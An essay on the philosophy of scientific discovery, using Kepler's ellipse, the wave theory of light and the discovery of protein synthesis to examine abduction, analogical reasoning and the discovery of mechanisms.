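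The number mattered because it gave the distance by which Mars fell inside a circular orbit. When Mars is at the side of such an orbit, the lines from the center to Mars and to the sun meet at a right angle, so the secant of the angle at Mars is Mars's distance from the sun divided by its distance from the center. The second distance is the radius, so if the radius is 100,000, a planet on the circle would be 100,429 from the sun. If Mars were instead 100,000 from the sun, it would lie about 429 inside the circle, as the observations required. The missing 429 came from the eccentricity, and Kepler had not adjusted anything to get it.

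He then extended the correction to the whole orbit. Let β be the angle at the center, measured from the planet's farthest point. With the radius set to 1, Kepler's new rule for the distance between Mars and the sun comes to

r = 1 + e cos β.

The rule also removed a difficulty from earlier in the book, where Kepler had divided half the circle into three equal arcs and asked how much closer to the sun the planet comes in each. The figures below use an eccentricity of 0.0926 and a radius of 100,000.

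| Arc, from the farthest point | Approach to the sun on a circle | Approach under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| First 60° | 4,323 | 4,630 |
| Middle 60° | 9,230 | 9,260 |
| Last 60° | 4,967 | 4,630 |

The first and last approaches are unequal on a circle, and Kepler could think of no natural cause for this. They are equal under the new rule, and he wrote that what had plagued him before now "turns into an argument that we found the truth".

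The rule gave him distances but not yet a shape. Kepler first combined them with the wrong directions, which produced a curve with bulging sides that did not fit. He put the rule aside and tried an ellipse, as if it were a different idea, and then found that the two agree and called himself ridiculous for not having seen it. As Holder shows, the proof takes one line. To turn a circle into the right ellipse, leave its long axis alone and shrink its width by the factor √(1 − e²). By Pythagoras's theorem, the distance from the sun is then given by

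r² = (e + cos β)² + (1 − e²) sin² β = (1 + e cos β)².

This puts the sun at one of the ellipse's two foci, the points whose distances from any place on the curve always add up to the same total. For Mars, the factor is 0.9957, so the ellipse is less than half a percent narrower than the circle.

### Mill's description and Peirce's retroduction

Whewell used this case to illustrate colligation. In his view, Kepler supplied the idea of an ellipse from his own mind and used it to connect the positions of Mars. John Stuart Mill replied that Kepler had only described the positions, and that his only real inference was that Mars would follow the same curve where nobody had observed it.

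In *Kinds of Reasoning*, Peirce complains that Mill seems to imagine Tycho's observations had given Kepler all the places of Mars in space, leaving him only to generalize from them. But Tycho had recorded directions as seen from a moving earth. To get a distance, Kepler used the fact that Mars returns to the same point in its orbit every 687 days, when the earth is somewhere else. The lines of sight on two such dates cross at Mars, but to draw them Kepler needed the earth's positions, so he first had to correct the earth's orbit. Most of the places of Mars that he supposedly started with were therefore results of theory. Peirce had once described the work much as Mill did, writing in *The Fixation of Belief* (1877) that Kepler undertook to draw a curve through the places of Mars.

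Mill was right that an ellipse describes where Mars goes but not why. This left Kepler unsatisfied, and he spent a long chapter looking for a cause. But Peirce's argument does not depend on the ellipse being a cause. *Peirce on Kepler*, a blog post by Oddly Influenced, reprints the passage in which Peirce calls Kepler's work "the greatest piece of Retroductive reasoning ever performed" (retroduction is another of his names for abduction). Peirce says this because Kepler never changed his theory capriciously and always had a sound motive for the particular change he made. In a manuscript on logic, Peirce identified one abduction within Kepler's work. Kepler noticed that the directions of Mars were what they would be if it moved in an ellipse. This inclined him toward the idea enough to check whether its other predictions were true, though he did not conclude from it that the orbit was an ellipse.

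### Reasons for a kind of hypothesis

Hanson took up the case in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958). He thought philosophers of science had studied only what happens after someone proposes a hypothesis, when scientists deduce predictions from it and test them. Kepler had worked in the other direction, from Tycho's observations back "first to one hypothesis, then to another, then to another". By 1960 Hanson had put this reasoning into a schema, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. In short:

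1. Someone encounters surprising phenomena.
2. The phenomena would not be surprising if a hypothesis of type H were true, because they would follow from it as a matter of course.
3. So there is good reason to work out a hypothesis of type H.

Peirce's schema has nearly the same form, but its conclusion is about one hypothesis, A. In *The Idea of a Logic of Discovery* (1965), reprinted in the posthumous collection *What I Do Not Believe, and Other Essays*, Hanson explained why he had changed this. He had originally distinguished reasons for accepting a hypothesis, which are reasons to think it true, from reasons for suggesting it, which make it a plausible conjecture. The philosopher Herbert Feigl objected that these are the same sort of reason and differ only in amount, since a new conjecture has less evidence behind it. In response, Hanson gave up the claim that there are two kinds of reasons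 for a single, fully specified hypothesis. He called his earlier account, along with Aristotle's and Peirce's, "vague, ambiguous and even incoherent". He instead contrasted reasons for accepting a particular hypothesis with reasons for expecting that the successful hypothesis, whatever its details, will be of a certain kind.

His example was Isaac Newton. In 1665 Newton could already give reasons for expecting gravity to weaken with the square of distance, though he did not have the rest of his theory until much later and did not publish the law until 1687. Kepler's third law makes the square of a planet's period, T², proportional to the cube of its distance, r³. For a body moving in a circle, the force toward the center is proportional to r/T². Replacing T² with r³ gives a force proportional to r/r³, or 1/r².

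Hanson granted that the logical test is the same whether a scientist works forward from a hypothesis or backward from a surprising fact. The fact must follow from the hypothesis together with what the scientist already knows. But he denied that the difference between the two directions was only psychological. Consistent premises never lead to contradictory conclusions, but someone who works backward from one fact can arrive at incompatible premises. For example, "John is male" follows from both "John is a bachelor" and "John is a married uncle", but John cannot be both.

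Kepler's move from the circle to some kind of oval fits this account well. Mars was surprisingly close to the sun at the sides of its orbit. This would be expected if the orbit were an oval that lay inside the circle there, so Kepler had reason to look for an oval before he knew which one. The egg and the ellipse are both ovals, and when the egg failed he still had good reason to look for another.

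Kepler's ideas about force also favored one type of hypothesis over another. He asked how a planet could keep a fixed distance from the center of a circle with nothing there to mark it, and he preferred rules that a planet could follow using only the sun and the stars. The error of eight arcminutes fits Hanson's schema less well, since it gave Kepler a reason to drop something from his model without suggesting a replacement. The secant of 5°18′ doesn't fit at all, because the schema gives no reason to look up that number, and Kepler himself acknowledged that he may have come across it by chance. He had a reason of Hanson's kind only after he noticed the number, which was that a rule replacing 100,429 with 100,000 would make the 429 unsurprising.

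### Objections to Hanson's account

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is now widely agreed that Hanson's reconstruction of the episode is historically inadequate. The entry cites a 1985 paper by Lugg, who does not deny that Kepler's research had a logic. One difficulty is that Hanson attributes so much of Kepler's result to the observations. The historian Owen Gingerich told Scientific American that Tycho's observations showed the orbit was not a circle, "but the choice of an ellipse was largely theoretical". Another is that Kepler's book is not a chronological record of his research. Holder thinks Kepler placed chapter 39, which anticipates the final answer, ahead of the main calculations to prepare the reader, so some of the reasons in the book may have come to Kepler later than its order suggests.

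Hanson could accept Gingerich's point, because theoretical reasons are still reasons, and reasons for a type of hypothesis will often be theoretical. Davey (2022) offers a further defense in *What Is Kuhn's Problem?*. He argues that Kepler thought of an ellipse early, as anyone with enough mathematics might have, and rejected it. Kepler's achievement was to make the ellipse reasonable by showing in detail how the simpler hypotheses failed. The ellipse still needed confirmation after that. This account fits Kepler's own story better than a sudden insight does, but it means that much of what Hanson called discovery took place after Kepler had thought of the ellipse.

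Schaffner shares Laudan's complaint that Hanson offers a way to evaluate hypotheses but not to conceive of them. Like Frankfurt's objection to Peirce, this is hard to answer if the hypothesis is fully specified. Hanson can partly answer it by appealing to types of hypothesis. Kepler could conclude that the orbit was an oval without having a particular oval in mind, by dropping only the assumption that it was a circle and keeping the rest of what he knew. Newton calculated the form of his law from results he already had. In both cases, reasoning supplied only part of the content of the eventual hypothesis. Hanson admitted that discovery may depend on hunches and that nobody could write a manual for it. Matthew Lund, who edited the collection of Hanson's essays, says that Hanson gradually moved from a method for producing hypotheses toward an analysis of their plausibility.

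Like Peirce's schema, Hanson's allows too many hypotheses, since infinitely many curves lie 429 units inside the circle at the sides of the orbit. His best reply is that scientists don't reason from the surprising fact alone. They also rely on established facts and on considerations such as analogy, symmetry and simplicity, which he thought philosophers should study as part of discovery. Kepler narrowed his choices in this way, by demanding a rule that a force could produce and by taking the equal approaches in the table as a good sign. But the schema doesn't include these considerations, so it leaves out most of what distinguished the ellipse from the other ovals.

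The philosopher Carl Kordig, in *Discovery and Justification* (1978), divides the process into initial thinking, plausibility and acceptability. He says that nobody needs a reason to think of a hypothesis, but that a hypothesis needs good reasons to be plausible and more good reasons to be acceptable. Like Feigl, he thinks plausibility and acceptability differ only in degree. Hanson's reply to Feigl doesn't fully answer this view. If Kepler had reason to expect an oval of some kind, he also had reason to accept the vaguer claim that the orbit is an oval. Hanson has then shown that evidence can support a general claim before it supports a specific one, and Kordig could easily agree with that.

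Kepler's case supports a better answer than the one Hanson gave. The Linda Hall Library says that Kepler tried the ellipse "just as an approximation". Geometers had understood ellipses since antiquity, so an ellipse was much easier to calculate with than the egg-shaped orbit. That was a good reason to try it, but it was no evidence that Mars moves in one. Reasons for trying a hypothesis can therefore differ from reasons for accepting it in more than degree, since no amount of convenience would make the ellipse acceptable as the true orbit. But convenience is a reason to pursue a hypothesis, and Hanson mostly wrote about what makes one plausible.

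### Whether a derivation can support its result

Kordig and Hanson both assume that passing tests is what justifies accepting a hypothesis. Nickles disagrees, and distinguishes consequential from generative support. Consequential support comes from deducing predictions from a hypothesis and comparing them with the facts. Generative support comes from showing that the hypothesis follows from what we already have good reason to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Newton, who claimed to deduce propositions from phenomena, with Christiaan Huygens, who judged propositions by their consequences. Nickles counts a derivation as support even if the discoverer reached the hypothesis another way and someone worked out the derivation later.

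Hanson's example of the inverse-square law shows that a hypothesis can be well supported before anyone tests a new prediction from it. If Kepler's third law and the formula for circular motion are both well supported, so is the conclusion that gravity weakens with the square of distance, at least for circular orbits.

The ellipse is a less clear case, because only part of it follows from the observations. Kepler's distances ruled out the circle and fixed the width of the orbit, and if the orbit is an ellipse of that width, the known position of the sun has to be one of its foci. But his measurements did not imply that the orbit is an ellipse rather than another curve of about the same width. He supported that claim by its consequences, checking the new distances against observations all around the orbit.

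Kepler also tried to derive his rule from a physical cause. He proposed that each planet is a giant magnet with one pole that the sun attracts and another that it repels. If the magnet's axis always points in the same direction, the pull toward the sun at each moment depends on the sine of an angle, and the planet's total approach depends on the sum of those sines. Kepler added up the sines for the first 30 degrees and got an approach of 13,691 parts in 100,000, where his rule requires 13,397. He argued that a second error in the calculation makes up for the difference. He already knew the answer he wanted, and he admitted that the earth's axis points the wrong way for the theory to work. He nevertheless derived the general shape of the orbits from physics of this kind in his later textbook, the *Epitome of Copernican Astronomy*, and left out the argument from observations. That derivation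 supports its conclusion only as far as its premises are credible, and magnetism does not steer the planets.

Peirce made a different claim about Kepler, that a theory reached through well-motivated changes stands "upon a totally different logical footing" from one guessed at random, even if both fit the observations. This is partly right, because someone who hit on the ellipse by luck would know that it fits, but not that the circle and the egg fail, or by how much. Kepler could count those failures as evidence for the ellipse. But a stranger given a list of the curves he tried and the size of each error would have had the same evidence without following any of his reasoning. Those failures support the ellipse only over the curves Kepler tried, and they don't show how many other ovals might have fit Tycho's observations equally well.

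## The wave theory of light: hypotheses from analogy

Hanson thought analogy was one of the things that help scientists decide what kind of hypothesis to look for. For light, the most important analogy was with sound. It led physicists to think, correctly, that light is a wave. It also led them to think, wrongly, that this wave needs a material medium, as sound needs air, and that it vibrates along its direction of travel.

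### From Huygens to Fresnel

Christiaan Huygens presented his theory of light in Paris in 1678 and published it in 1690 as the *Treatise on Light*. He pointed out that light takes time to travel, as sound does, and that beams of light cross without disturbing one another, which streams of particles would be unlikely to do. He concluded that light, like sound, is a movement passing through matter. The matter could not be air, because a bell in a jar goes silent but stays visible when someone pumps out the air. Huygens therefore supposed that a much finer substance, the ether, fills all space. His waves were irregular pulses with no fixed length, and he did not try to explain color.

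Isaac Newton objected to the wave theory that people can hear a bell behind a hill but cannot see it. He also discussed Iceland spar, a crystal that splits a beam of light in two. What happens to each beam in a second crystal depends on how that crystal is turned. Newton concluded that a ray of light has "sides", whereas a vibration along the line of travel would be the same on every side.

The English physician Thomas Young had worked on sound before he turned to light. In papers of 1800 and 1801, he compared the two and took up Leonhard Euler's suggestion that color depends on the frequency of a wave, as pitch does. When two musical notes are slightly out of tune, their waves alternately reinforce and cancel each other, and a listener hears the sound swell and fade. Young argued that light waves from a single source should also reinforce or cancel each other when they reach the same place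 by two routes. They reinforce if the routes differ by a whole number of wavelengths, and cancel if they differ by an odd number of half wavelengths. In 1803 he held a narrow slip of card in a thin sunbeam and saw bands inside its shadow. The bands vanished when he blocked the light passing on one side of the card, so they required light from both sides.

Light of wavelength λ passing through two narrow openings a distance d apart produces bands about λL/d apart on a screen at distance L. If the openings are 1 millimeter apart and the screen is 2 meters away, green light with a wavelength of 0.00055 millimeters gives bands 1.1 millimeters apart. Light's small wavelength also resolves Newton's objection about the hill. Waves bend noticeably only around things that are not much larger than their wavelength, and the note orchestras tune to has a wavelength of about 78 centimeters, or about 1.4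 million times that of green light. Young later said he had found his rule while thinking about Newton's experiments, so he did not rely only on the analogy with sound.

In 1818 the French engineer Augustin-Jean Fresnel used waves to calculate how light spreads around obstacles. Siméon Denis Poisson worked out that, if Fresnel was right, the shadow of a small round disc should have a bright spot at its center, which he thought absurd. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. But Fresnel and Arago also discovered that the two beams from Iceland spar never produce bright and dark bands when they meet, although they should if both vibrate along the line of travel. Young suggested in 1817 that some of the vibration might be sideways, and by 1821 Fresnel had concluded that all of it is.

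Physicists kept the ether for much longer, although sideways vibrations made it harder to believe in. Such vibrations require a medium that resists changes of shape, as a solid does, yet the planets move through the ether without slowing down. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the earth's motion through it, and in 1905 Albert Einstein did without it.

### Hesse's neutral analogy

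The philosopher Mary Hesse analyzed this case in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966). As the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) explains in *Analogy*, Hesse paired loudness with brightness and pitch with color, and called such similarities between two domains horizontal relations. Her vertical relations hold within one domain and must be causal. For example, a stronger vibration makes a sound louder, and a faster one raises its pitch.

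Hesse also used a distinction that the economist John Maynard Keynes drew in 1921. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) calls the familiar domain, here sound, the source, and the domain under investigation, here light, the target. The positive analogy is the set of known similarities between them, the negative analogy is the set of known differences, and the neutral analogy is the set of facts about the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target.

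| Sound | Status for light around 1700 | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Echoes from a cliff | Positive: light reflects from a mirror | Holds |
| Bends around a hill | Negative: light casts sharp shadows | Light bends, but very little |
| Has a pitch that depends on frequency | Neutral | Holds for color |
| Can cancel another sound | Neutral | Holds |
| Needs a material medium | Neutral | Fails |
| Vibrates along its line of travel | Neutral | Fails |

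New hypotheses come from the neutral rows, because people have already decided whether the others hold. In 1700 nobody had a sure way to tell which neutral rows would hold. Counting similarities does not help. Achinstein pointed out that "has the same color as," applied to swans, has the same formal properties as "is congruent with," applied to line segments. Swans of one color gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

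Hesse instead set three requirements. The two domains must have observable similarities, the feature carried over must be causally connected with those similarities, and the domains must not be known to differ in an essential property or causal relation. The idea that light needs a medium easily meets the second requirement, since air carries echoes. Both the wave and the ether would therefore have met Hesse's requirements. This counts against her account less than it might seem to, because she offered no measure of how probable an analogy makes its conclusion. Her requirements are best understood as a test of whether a hypothesis is worth pursuing, and the ether was worth pursuing even though it does not exist.

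Her third requirement is too strict. Hesse held that the analogy between heat and a flowing liquid became unacceptable once physicists learned that heat is not conserved. By the same reasoning, physicists should have given up the analogy between sound and light when they gave up the ether, but Young's rule still predicted the bands correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that what counts as an essential property depends on the argument being made. It favors Paul Bartha's approach, which is to spell out how the source's known features lead to the further feature being inferred, then check whether the target lacks anything that connection requires. Young's rule depends on regular waves that add together where they meet, so it could survive without air or vibration along the line of travel.

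The analogy with sound misled physicists again later in the nineteenth century. Heated gases give off light at a few sharply defined frequencies. Some physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks and looked for frequencies related in the same way as those of a vibrating body. The analogy guided a research program for years before quantum theory gave an entirely different explanation.

### Structure mapping

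Hesse explained which analogies deserve attention, but not how people get from an analogy to a new claim. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, proposed a set of rules for this. The first step is to write down what someone knows about each domain as objects and statements about them. A statement about one object is an attribute, and a statement that connects two or more objects is a relation. A higher-order relation connects whole statements, as when one fact causes another. A very simple description of echoes and mirrors might look like this:

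| Sound | Light |
|---|---|
| LOUD(sound) | |
| FRIGHTENS(sound, sheep) | |
| STRIKES(sound, cliff) | STRIKES(light, mirror) |
| RETURNS-FROM(sound, cliff) | RETURNS-FROM(light, mirror) |
| WAVE-IN(sound, air) | |
| CAUSE[AND[WAVE-IN(sound, air), STRIKES(sound, cliff)], RETURNS-FROM(sound, cliff)] | |

The next step is to align the two columns. Sound corresponds to light and the cliff to the mirror, because they play the same parts in the relations STRIKES and RETURNS-FROM. Attributes such as LOUD drop out, and it does not matter that cliffs and mirrors look nothing alike. Gentner then applies what she calls the systematicity principle, that people prefer to carry over relations belonging to a connected system. The statement about sheep is isolated, so it stays behind. The statement about waves belongs to a causal system that already matches in part, so people complete the system on the side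 of light:

CAUSE[AND[WAVE-IN(light, ?), STRIKES(light, mirror)], RETURNS-FROM(light, mirror)]

The question mark stands where air stood in the original. Nothing in the description of light corresponds to air, so anyone who accepts the inference has to suppose that something does, and Huygens called it ether. In this example, the same relation contains both the true idea, that light travels as waves, and the false one, that ether carries them.

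Gentner insisted that matching relations be identical, because she thought that requiring only similarity, as Hesse did, leads to an infinite regress. That would seem to rule out pairing loudness with brightness, but *The Structure-Mapping Engine* (Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, 1989) describes a computer program based on her theory that makes an exception for quantities. The program can pair the pressure of water with the temperature of coffee if the higher pressure causes water to flow and the higher temperature causes heat to flow. It could pair loudness with brightness in the same way, since both decrease with distance.

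The program takes two descriptions like those in the table and first finds every pair of statements that could match. It discards inconsistent combinations, such as those that match one object with two others, and assembles the rest into complete mappings. For each mapping, it lists the statements that could be carried over and calculates a score that favors large connected systems. In the heat example, one mapping pairs water with heat and another pairs water with coffee, since both are liquids. The first gets the higher score because it preserves the causal explanation of flow. The program does not find the source, and its score does not measure whether the inferences are true.

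According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Keith Holyoak and Paul Thagard's multiconstraint theory considers how similar people judge two items to be and what they want the analogy for, as well as structure. Someone explaining color, for example, would give more weight to pitch, while someone designing a telescope would care more about reflection. Holyoak and Thagard treat all three constraints as pressures rather than rules. Their program gives each possible pairing a starting strength and adjusts the strengths repeatedly until a coherent set of pairings emerges. This is a reasonable account of how people change their minds about an analogy, but it is no better at ruling out the ether, because a mistaken pairing can also fit well with the others.

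### Where scientists look for analogies

Both theories begin after someone has thought of comparing light with sound. People often miss useful comparisons of this kind. Gentner describes a study by Máximo Trench and Ricardo Minervino in which participants had to argue for something by analogy, in situations that paralleled the plots of popular films they had seen. Seventy percent used the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, but only 30 percent did when it didn't. Experts do better in their own fields, which may be one reason it helped that Young knew a good deal about sound.

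For *How scientists think*, Dunbar spent a year studying how scientists use analogies in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. He recorded their weekly meetings because he had found that scientists often could not remember afterward how an idea had developed. Two people independently coded every analogy in 16 meetings, four from each laboratory. They counted a comparison only if the speaker used it to explain or change an idea, not simply to remark that two things were alike.

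| Source of the analogy | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The same organism | 40 | HIV in the body and HIV in a test tube |
| Another organism | 57 | The Ebola virus and the herpes virus |
| Outside biology | 2 | A monkey typing Shakespeare and a chance laboratory result |

The scientists used 23 of the 99 analogies to form hypotheses. They used the two from outside biology only to explain something to colleagues. More than half of the comparisons with other organisms came from a routine procedure. A scientist who wants to know what a gene does can search a database for genes with a similar sequence. If the function of one of them is known, the scientist can suppose that the new gene does the same.

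Dunbar suggests that many famous distant analogies may also have served to explain discoveries already made. That does not seem true of Young, who published his comparison of light with sound before his rule for the bands. The count may also depend on the field. Organisms share genes because they share ancestors, so biologists have good reason to look at other organisms first, whereas physicists did not yet understand anything closely related to light. Also, 16 ordinary meetings would probably not include the kind of analogy that changes a field once in a century.

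A source from a nearby field can resemble the target in structure as well as on the surface. Dunbar and Blanchette report in *The in vivo/in vitro approach to cognition* that scientists often relied on structural similarities, unlike the subjects in many memory experiments.

### The choice of representation

The table of statements about echoes and mirrors makes the analogy look easier to find than it was, because it already describes both in the same words. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, raised this kind of objection to the Structure-Mapping Engine and to BACON, a program that looks for laws in numerical data. They argued that deciding how to describe a situation is a large part of understanding it and cannot be separated from the rest of thinking, so programmers who supply the descriptions have already solved much of the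 problem themselves.

Small changes to the table can change the conclusion. If the causal statement had contained WAVE(sound) instead of WAVE-IN(sound, air), the same procedure would have concluded that light is a wave without implying a medium. The two statements about mirrors would also match a ball bouncing off a wall, and René Descartes did compare light with a tennis ball. The description must include more than reflection to favor sound over a ball.

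Melanie Mitchell and Douglas Hofstadter's program Copycat builds its descriptions while it looks for an analogy. It answers questions such as "If abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to?" Most people say ijl, and Copycat can reach that answer by finding that the last letter moved one place along the alphabet. Its designers gave it concepts such as "successor" and "leftmost", but the program determines which ones matter in a given problem.

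In *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) replied that a program can build descriptions and compare them in separate steps, alternating between the two. They added that the descriptions given to the Structure-Mapping Engine usually contain irrelevant and misleading material, and that other programs sometimes write those descriptions. One of their examples is PHINEAS, a program that used the engine to explain why a hot brick cools in water. It had no theory of heat, so it found an earlier case in which liquid flowed until two pressures were equal, and proposed a new process in which temperature takes the place of pressure. It still had to work out what takes the place of the liquid. Eighteenth-century chemists filled the same gap with caloric, a weightless fluid that, like the ether, turned out not to exist.

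This reply shows that researchers can usefully study the comparison of two descriptions on its own. It does not fully answer the objection, since people still chose the vocabulary PHINEAS used to describe liquids and temperatures. To compare color with pitch, Young had to describe color as having a frequency, which nobody could see by looking at a color.

Large language models work from ordinary text, so nobody has to write such descriptions for them. Gentner reports conflicting results on whether they can reason by analogy. In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues found that GPT-3 performed quite well compared with people on a range of analogy problems. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then tested GPT-3 and GPT-4 on similar problems that were unlikely to appear in the training data, and found that both models did substantially worse than people. Some of these were letter problems like Copycat's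 but with the alphabet in a different order. Webb, Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied in 2025 that such problems also require counting through an unfamiliar alphabet, and that GPT-4 could solve them when it could write and run code. These models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The letter problems also supply the source, so they do not test whether a model would think of a useful one by itself.

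## Protein synthesis: hypotheses about mechanisms

Young could take ideas about light from sound because physicists already understood sound fairly well. Biologists in the early 1950s had no well-understood process to compare with protein synthesis, but they knew they were looking for a mechanism and knew some of its parts. The philosopher of biology Lindley Darden thinks this kind of knowledge can guide people to a hypothesis.

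Darden (2002), in *Strategies for Discovering Mechanisms*, uses a definition she developed with Peter Machamer and Carl Craver. A mechanism consists of parts and activities organized so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to a finishing condition. In a complete description, each stage gives rise to the next. Someone who knows the first and third stages can therefore limit the search for the second to things that the first could produce and that could produce the third.

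### From amino acids and from DNA

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty standard kinds. In *On Protein Synthesis*, Crick (1958) argued that the order of amino acids in each protein is fixed, so that every molecule of hemoglobin in a person's blood has the same sequence, apart from occasional mistakes. To make a protein, a cell has to join amino acids with strong bonds, which takes energy, and put them in the right order. Biochemists mainly studied how the bonds form, while molecular biologists mainly studied how the order is determined.

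From the 1930s to the early 1950s, the leading theory was that the enzymes that digest proteins also build them, by working in reverse. Fry (2022), in *Crick's Adaptor Hypothesis and the Discovery of Transfer RNA*, notes that the theory survived for years after energy calculations had given evidence against it. Paul Zamecnik, who led a research group in Boston, accepted it at first. His group gave radioactive amino acids to slices of tissue and measured how much radioactivity ended up in protein. They found that protein synthesis needs ATP, the molecule that supplies energy for much of a cell's work.

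Experiments on intact slices of tissue couldn't show which components mattered, so in 1951 and 1952 Philip Siekevitz, a member of the group, ground up rat liver and separated it into fractions in a centrifuge. Most of the radioactive amino acid ended up in the microsomes, a fraction containing the particles of RNA and protein now called ribosomes. No fraction could make protein by itself, but the microsomes and the leftover liquid together made it as well as the whole mixture did. Something in the liquid was therefore essential.

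In 1955 Mahlon Hoagland reported that the liquid contained enzymes that prepare amino acids for joining:

amino acid + ATP → amino acid–AMP + pyrophosphate.

AMP is what remains of ATP after two of its three phosphates split off as pyrophosphate. An amino acid joined to AMP carries energy that can later help form a bond. In 1957 Hoagland, Zamecnik and Mary Stephenson announced that the amino acid then moves to a small RNA molecule and from there into protein. They had not been looking for such a molecule, which is now called transfer RNA.

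Molecular biologists started from DNA, which contains four kinds of bases. If the same number of bases stands for each amino acid, that number must be at least three, since pairs give only 16 combinations for twenty amino acids. In 1953 the physicist George Gamow proposed that amino acids fit directly into cavities between the bases, and his geometry produced exactly twenty cavity shapes.

Francis Crick objected that the bases had no feature that could distinguish similar amino acids. Valine and leucine, for example, differ only slightly in the size of an oily side group, and the bases have no oily surfaces of matching shapes. The bases instead have a pattern of sites that can form hydrogen bonds, the weak attractions that hold the two strands of DNA together. In a paper he circulated in early 1955, Crick therefore suggested that a special enzyme attaches each amino acid to a small adaptor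 molecule, which then pairs with the bases. James Watson replied that he disliked the adaptor idea.

Hoagland first heard of Crick's adaptor idea from Watson in late 1956, and Crick first heard of transfer RNA in January 1957. Crick did not immediately recognize it as his adaptor, because it was about sixty bases long and he thought three or so would be enough. He supposed that the enzymes cut it into smaller pieces. Hoagland and a colleague did not report until late 1960 that they could find no such pieces.

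Both groups also thought that the RNA in ribosomes carried the sequence for the protein. In 1961 Sydney Brenner, François Jacob and Matthew Meselson infected bacteria with a virus and found that new viral RNA attached to ribosomes the bacteria had made before the infection. Ribosomes could therefore make different proteins, and a separate molecule, messenger RNA, brought them the sequence. That year Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei added RNA containing only one kind of base to a cell-free extract, and the extract produced a chain of only one kind of amino acid.

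### Reasoning across the gaps

Darden calls reasoning from an earlier stage to a later one forward chaining, and reasoning from a later stage to an earlier one backward chaining. Watson and Crick reasoned forward in 1953 when they noticed that the two strands of DNA could separate and that each could then gain a new partner strand, one base at a time. The biochemists' experiments began with free amino acids, but Darden says they reasoned backward from the finished protein. Forming its strong bonds required energy, so they inferred that the preceding step must have involved a molecule that carried energy.

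| Gap | What researchers knew | What they had reason to look for | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| From free amino acids to a chain | Joining them takes energy | An energy-carrying form of each amino acid | Amino acids joined to AMP |
| From amino acids to the right order | Bases form hydrogen bonds but do not fit amino acids | A carrier with bases of its own, and an enzyme to load it | Transfer RNA and its enzymes |
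| From DNA to the place of assembly | Amoebas go on making protein after losing their nucleus, and most of their DNA with it | A copy of the sequence outside the nucleus | Messenger RNA |

In the last row, the reasoning correctly led researchers to RNA, but they chose the wrong type. Ribosomal RNA met every requirement they had thought of. It was outside the nucleus, at the site of protein assembly, and for a long time it was the only RNA anyone could detect in that part of the cell.

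Darden's second strategy, schema instantiation, begins with an abstract outline of a mechanism and replaces its general terms with specific parts. People can get an outline by removing the details from several similar cases. In natural selection, for example, organisms vary, their environment challenges them, and some do better than others as a result. The same outline, with cells that make different antibodies in place of organisms, gives the clonal selection theory of immunity. Someone can also sketch the roles first and then look for parts to fill them, as Watson did in 1952 when he wrote down that DNA leads to RNA, which leads to protein. Stegmann (2016), in *'Genetic Coding' Reconsidered*, finds that scientists in the 1950s used the word "code" for such sketches of how nucleic acids could put amino acids in order.

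The biochemists also had an outline, in which starting materials and energy yield an energy-rich intermediate and then a product, with enzymes helping at each step. It led them to look for activated amino acids. But the outline didn't include the RNA that sets the order of the amino acids, because that RNA is neither a starting material nor a product. Darden says the biochemists were surprised when RNA turned up attached to an amino acid.

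Modular subassembly, the third strategy, builds a hypothesis out of components already known from other mechanisms. Discovering one new component can greatly enlarge the hypothesis space, the set of all hypotheses that a given vocabulary and set of rules can express. In 1970 biologists discovered reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA back into DNA. It explained how certain viruses insert themselves into their hosts' DNA. In 1988 John Cairns and colleagues used it to explain why some bacteria seemed to produce more of the mutations they needed. They supposed that a bacterium makes varied RNA copies of a gene, somehow detects which one works, and writes that one back into its DNA. They never said how the bacterium might detect the working copy, and later experiments showed that the enzyme played no part.

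The old theory that digestive enzymes build proteins also fits this strategy. Biochemists knew of enzymes that cut chains between particular amino acids, and they hypothesized that the same enzymes could work in reverse to join amino acids together.

### Splitting a task and assigning the pieces

All three strategies assume that someone has already divided the process into stages or roles. *Discovering Complexity* (1993), by William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, describes how researchers do this. They split what a system does into smaller tasks (decomposition) and assign each task to a part of the system (localization). For instance, the biochemists split protein synthesis into activating amino acids and joining them, and assigned the first task to enzymes in the liquid and the second to the microsomes.

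Localization can go wrong when people assign a whole process to one part. In the nineteenth century many biologists believed that only living cells could ferment sugar into alcohol. In 1897 the chemist Eduard Buchner fermented sugar with juice pressed from yeast and attributed this to a single dissolved substance, "doubtless a protein", which he named zymase. His experiment refuted the claim about living cells, but Bechtel (1986) says in *Building Interlevel Theories* that his explanation was oversimplified in the opposite direction.

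The first sign of the error was that fermentation in the juice slowed sharply after a few minutes. A reaction does not consume the enzyme that speeds it up, so the juice was probably running out of something else. In 1906 Arthur Harden and William Young showed that zymase needed a second substance to work, which, unlike most enzymes, survived heating. They also found that adding phosphate sped up fermentation for a while, and that the extra carbon dioxide was proportional to the phosphate added.

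Harden and Young then made a different mistake by treating the sugar compound that took up the phosphate as a by-product. The compound fermented only slowly, and researchers assumed that a genuine intermediate must ferment at least as fast as sugar. But preparing the juice had destroyed enzymes needed to ferment it. In 1914 Carl Neuberg and Johannes Kerb proposed a pathway without phosphates. Their main intermediate, methylglyoxal, did not ferment in living cells at all, but researchers excused this as an artifact of adding it from outside. The pathway remained widely accepted for about twenty years.

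In the early 1930s Gustav Embden and Otto Meyerhof, who worked mostly on a nearly identical process in muscle, put the phosphate compounds back into the proposed pathway. ATP supplies phosphate to the sugar in the early steps, and later steps use phosphate to make new ATP, so the early steps depend on the later ones. Bechtel thinks they saw this because they asked what the muscle needed the reactions for, as well as which reactions took place. He adds that they could not have done it without three decades of work by people who isolated the enzymes and compounds one at a time.

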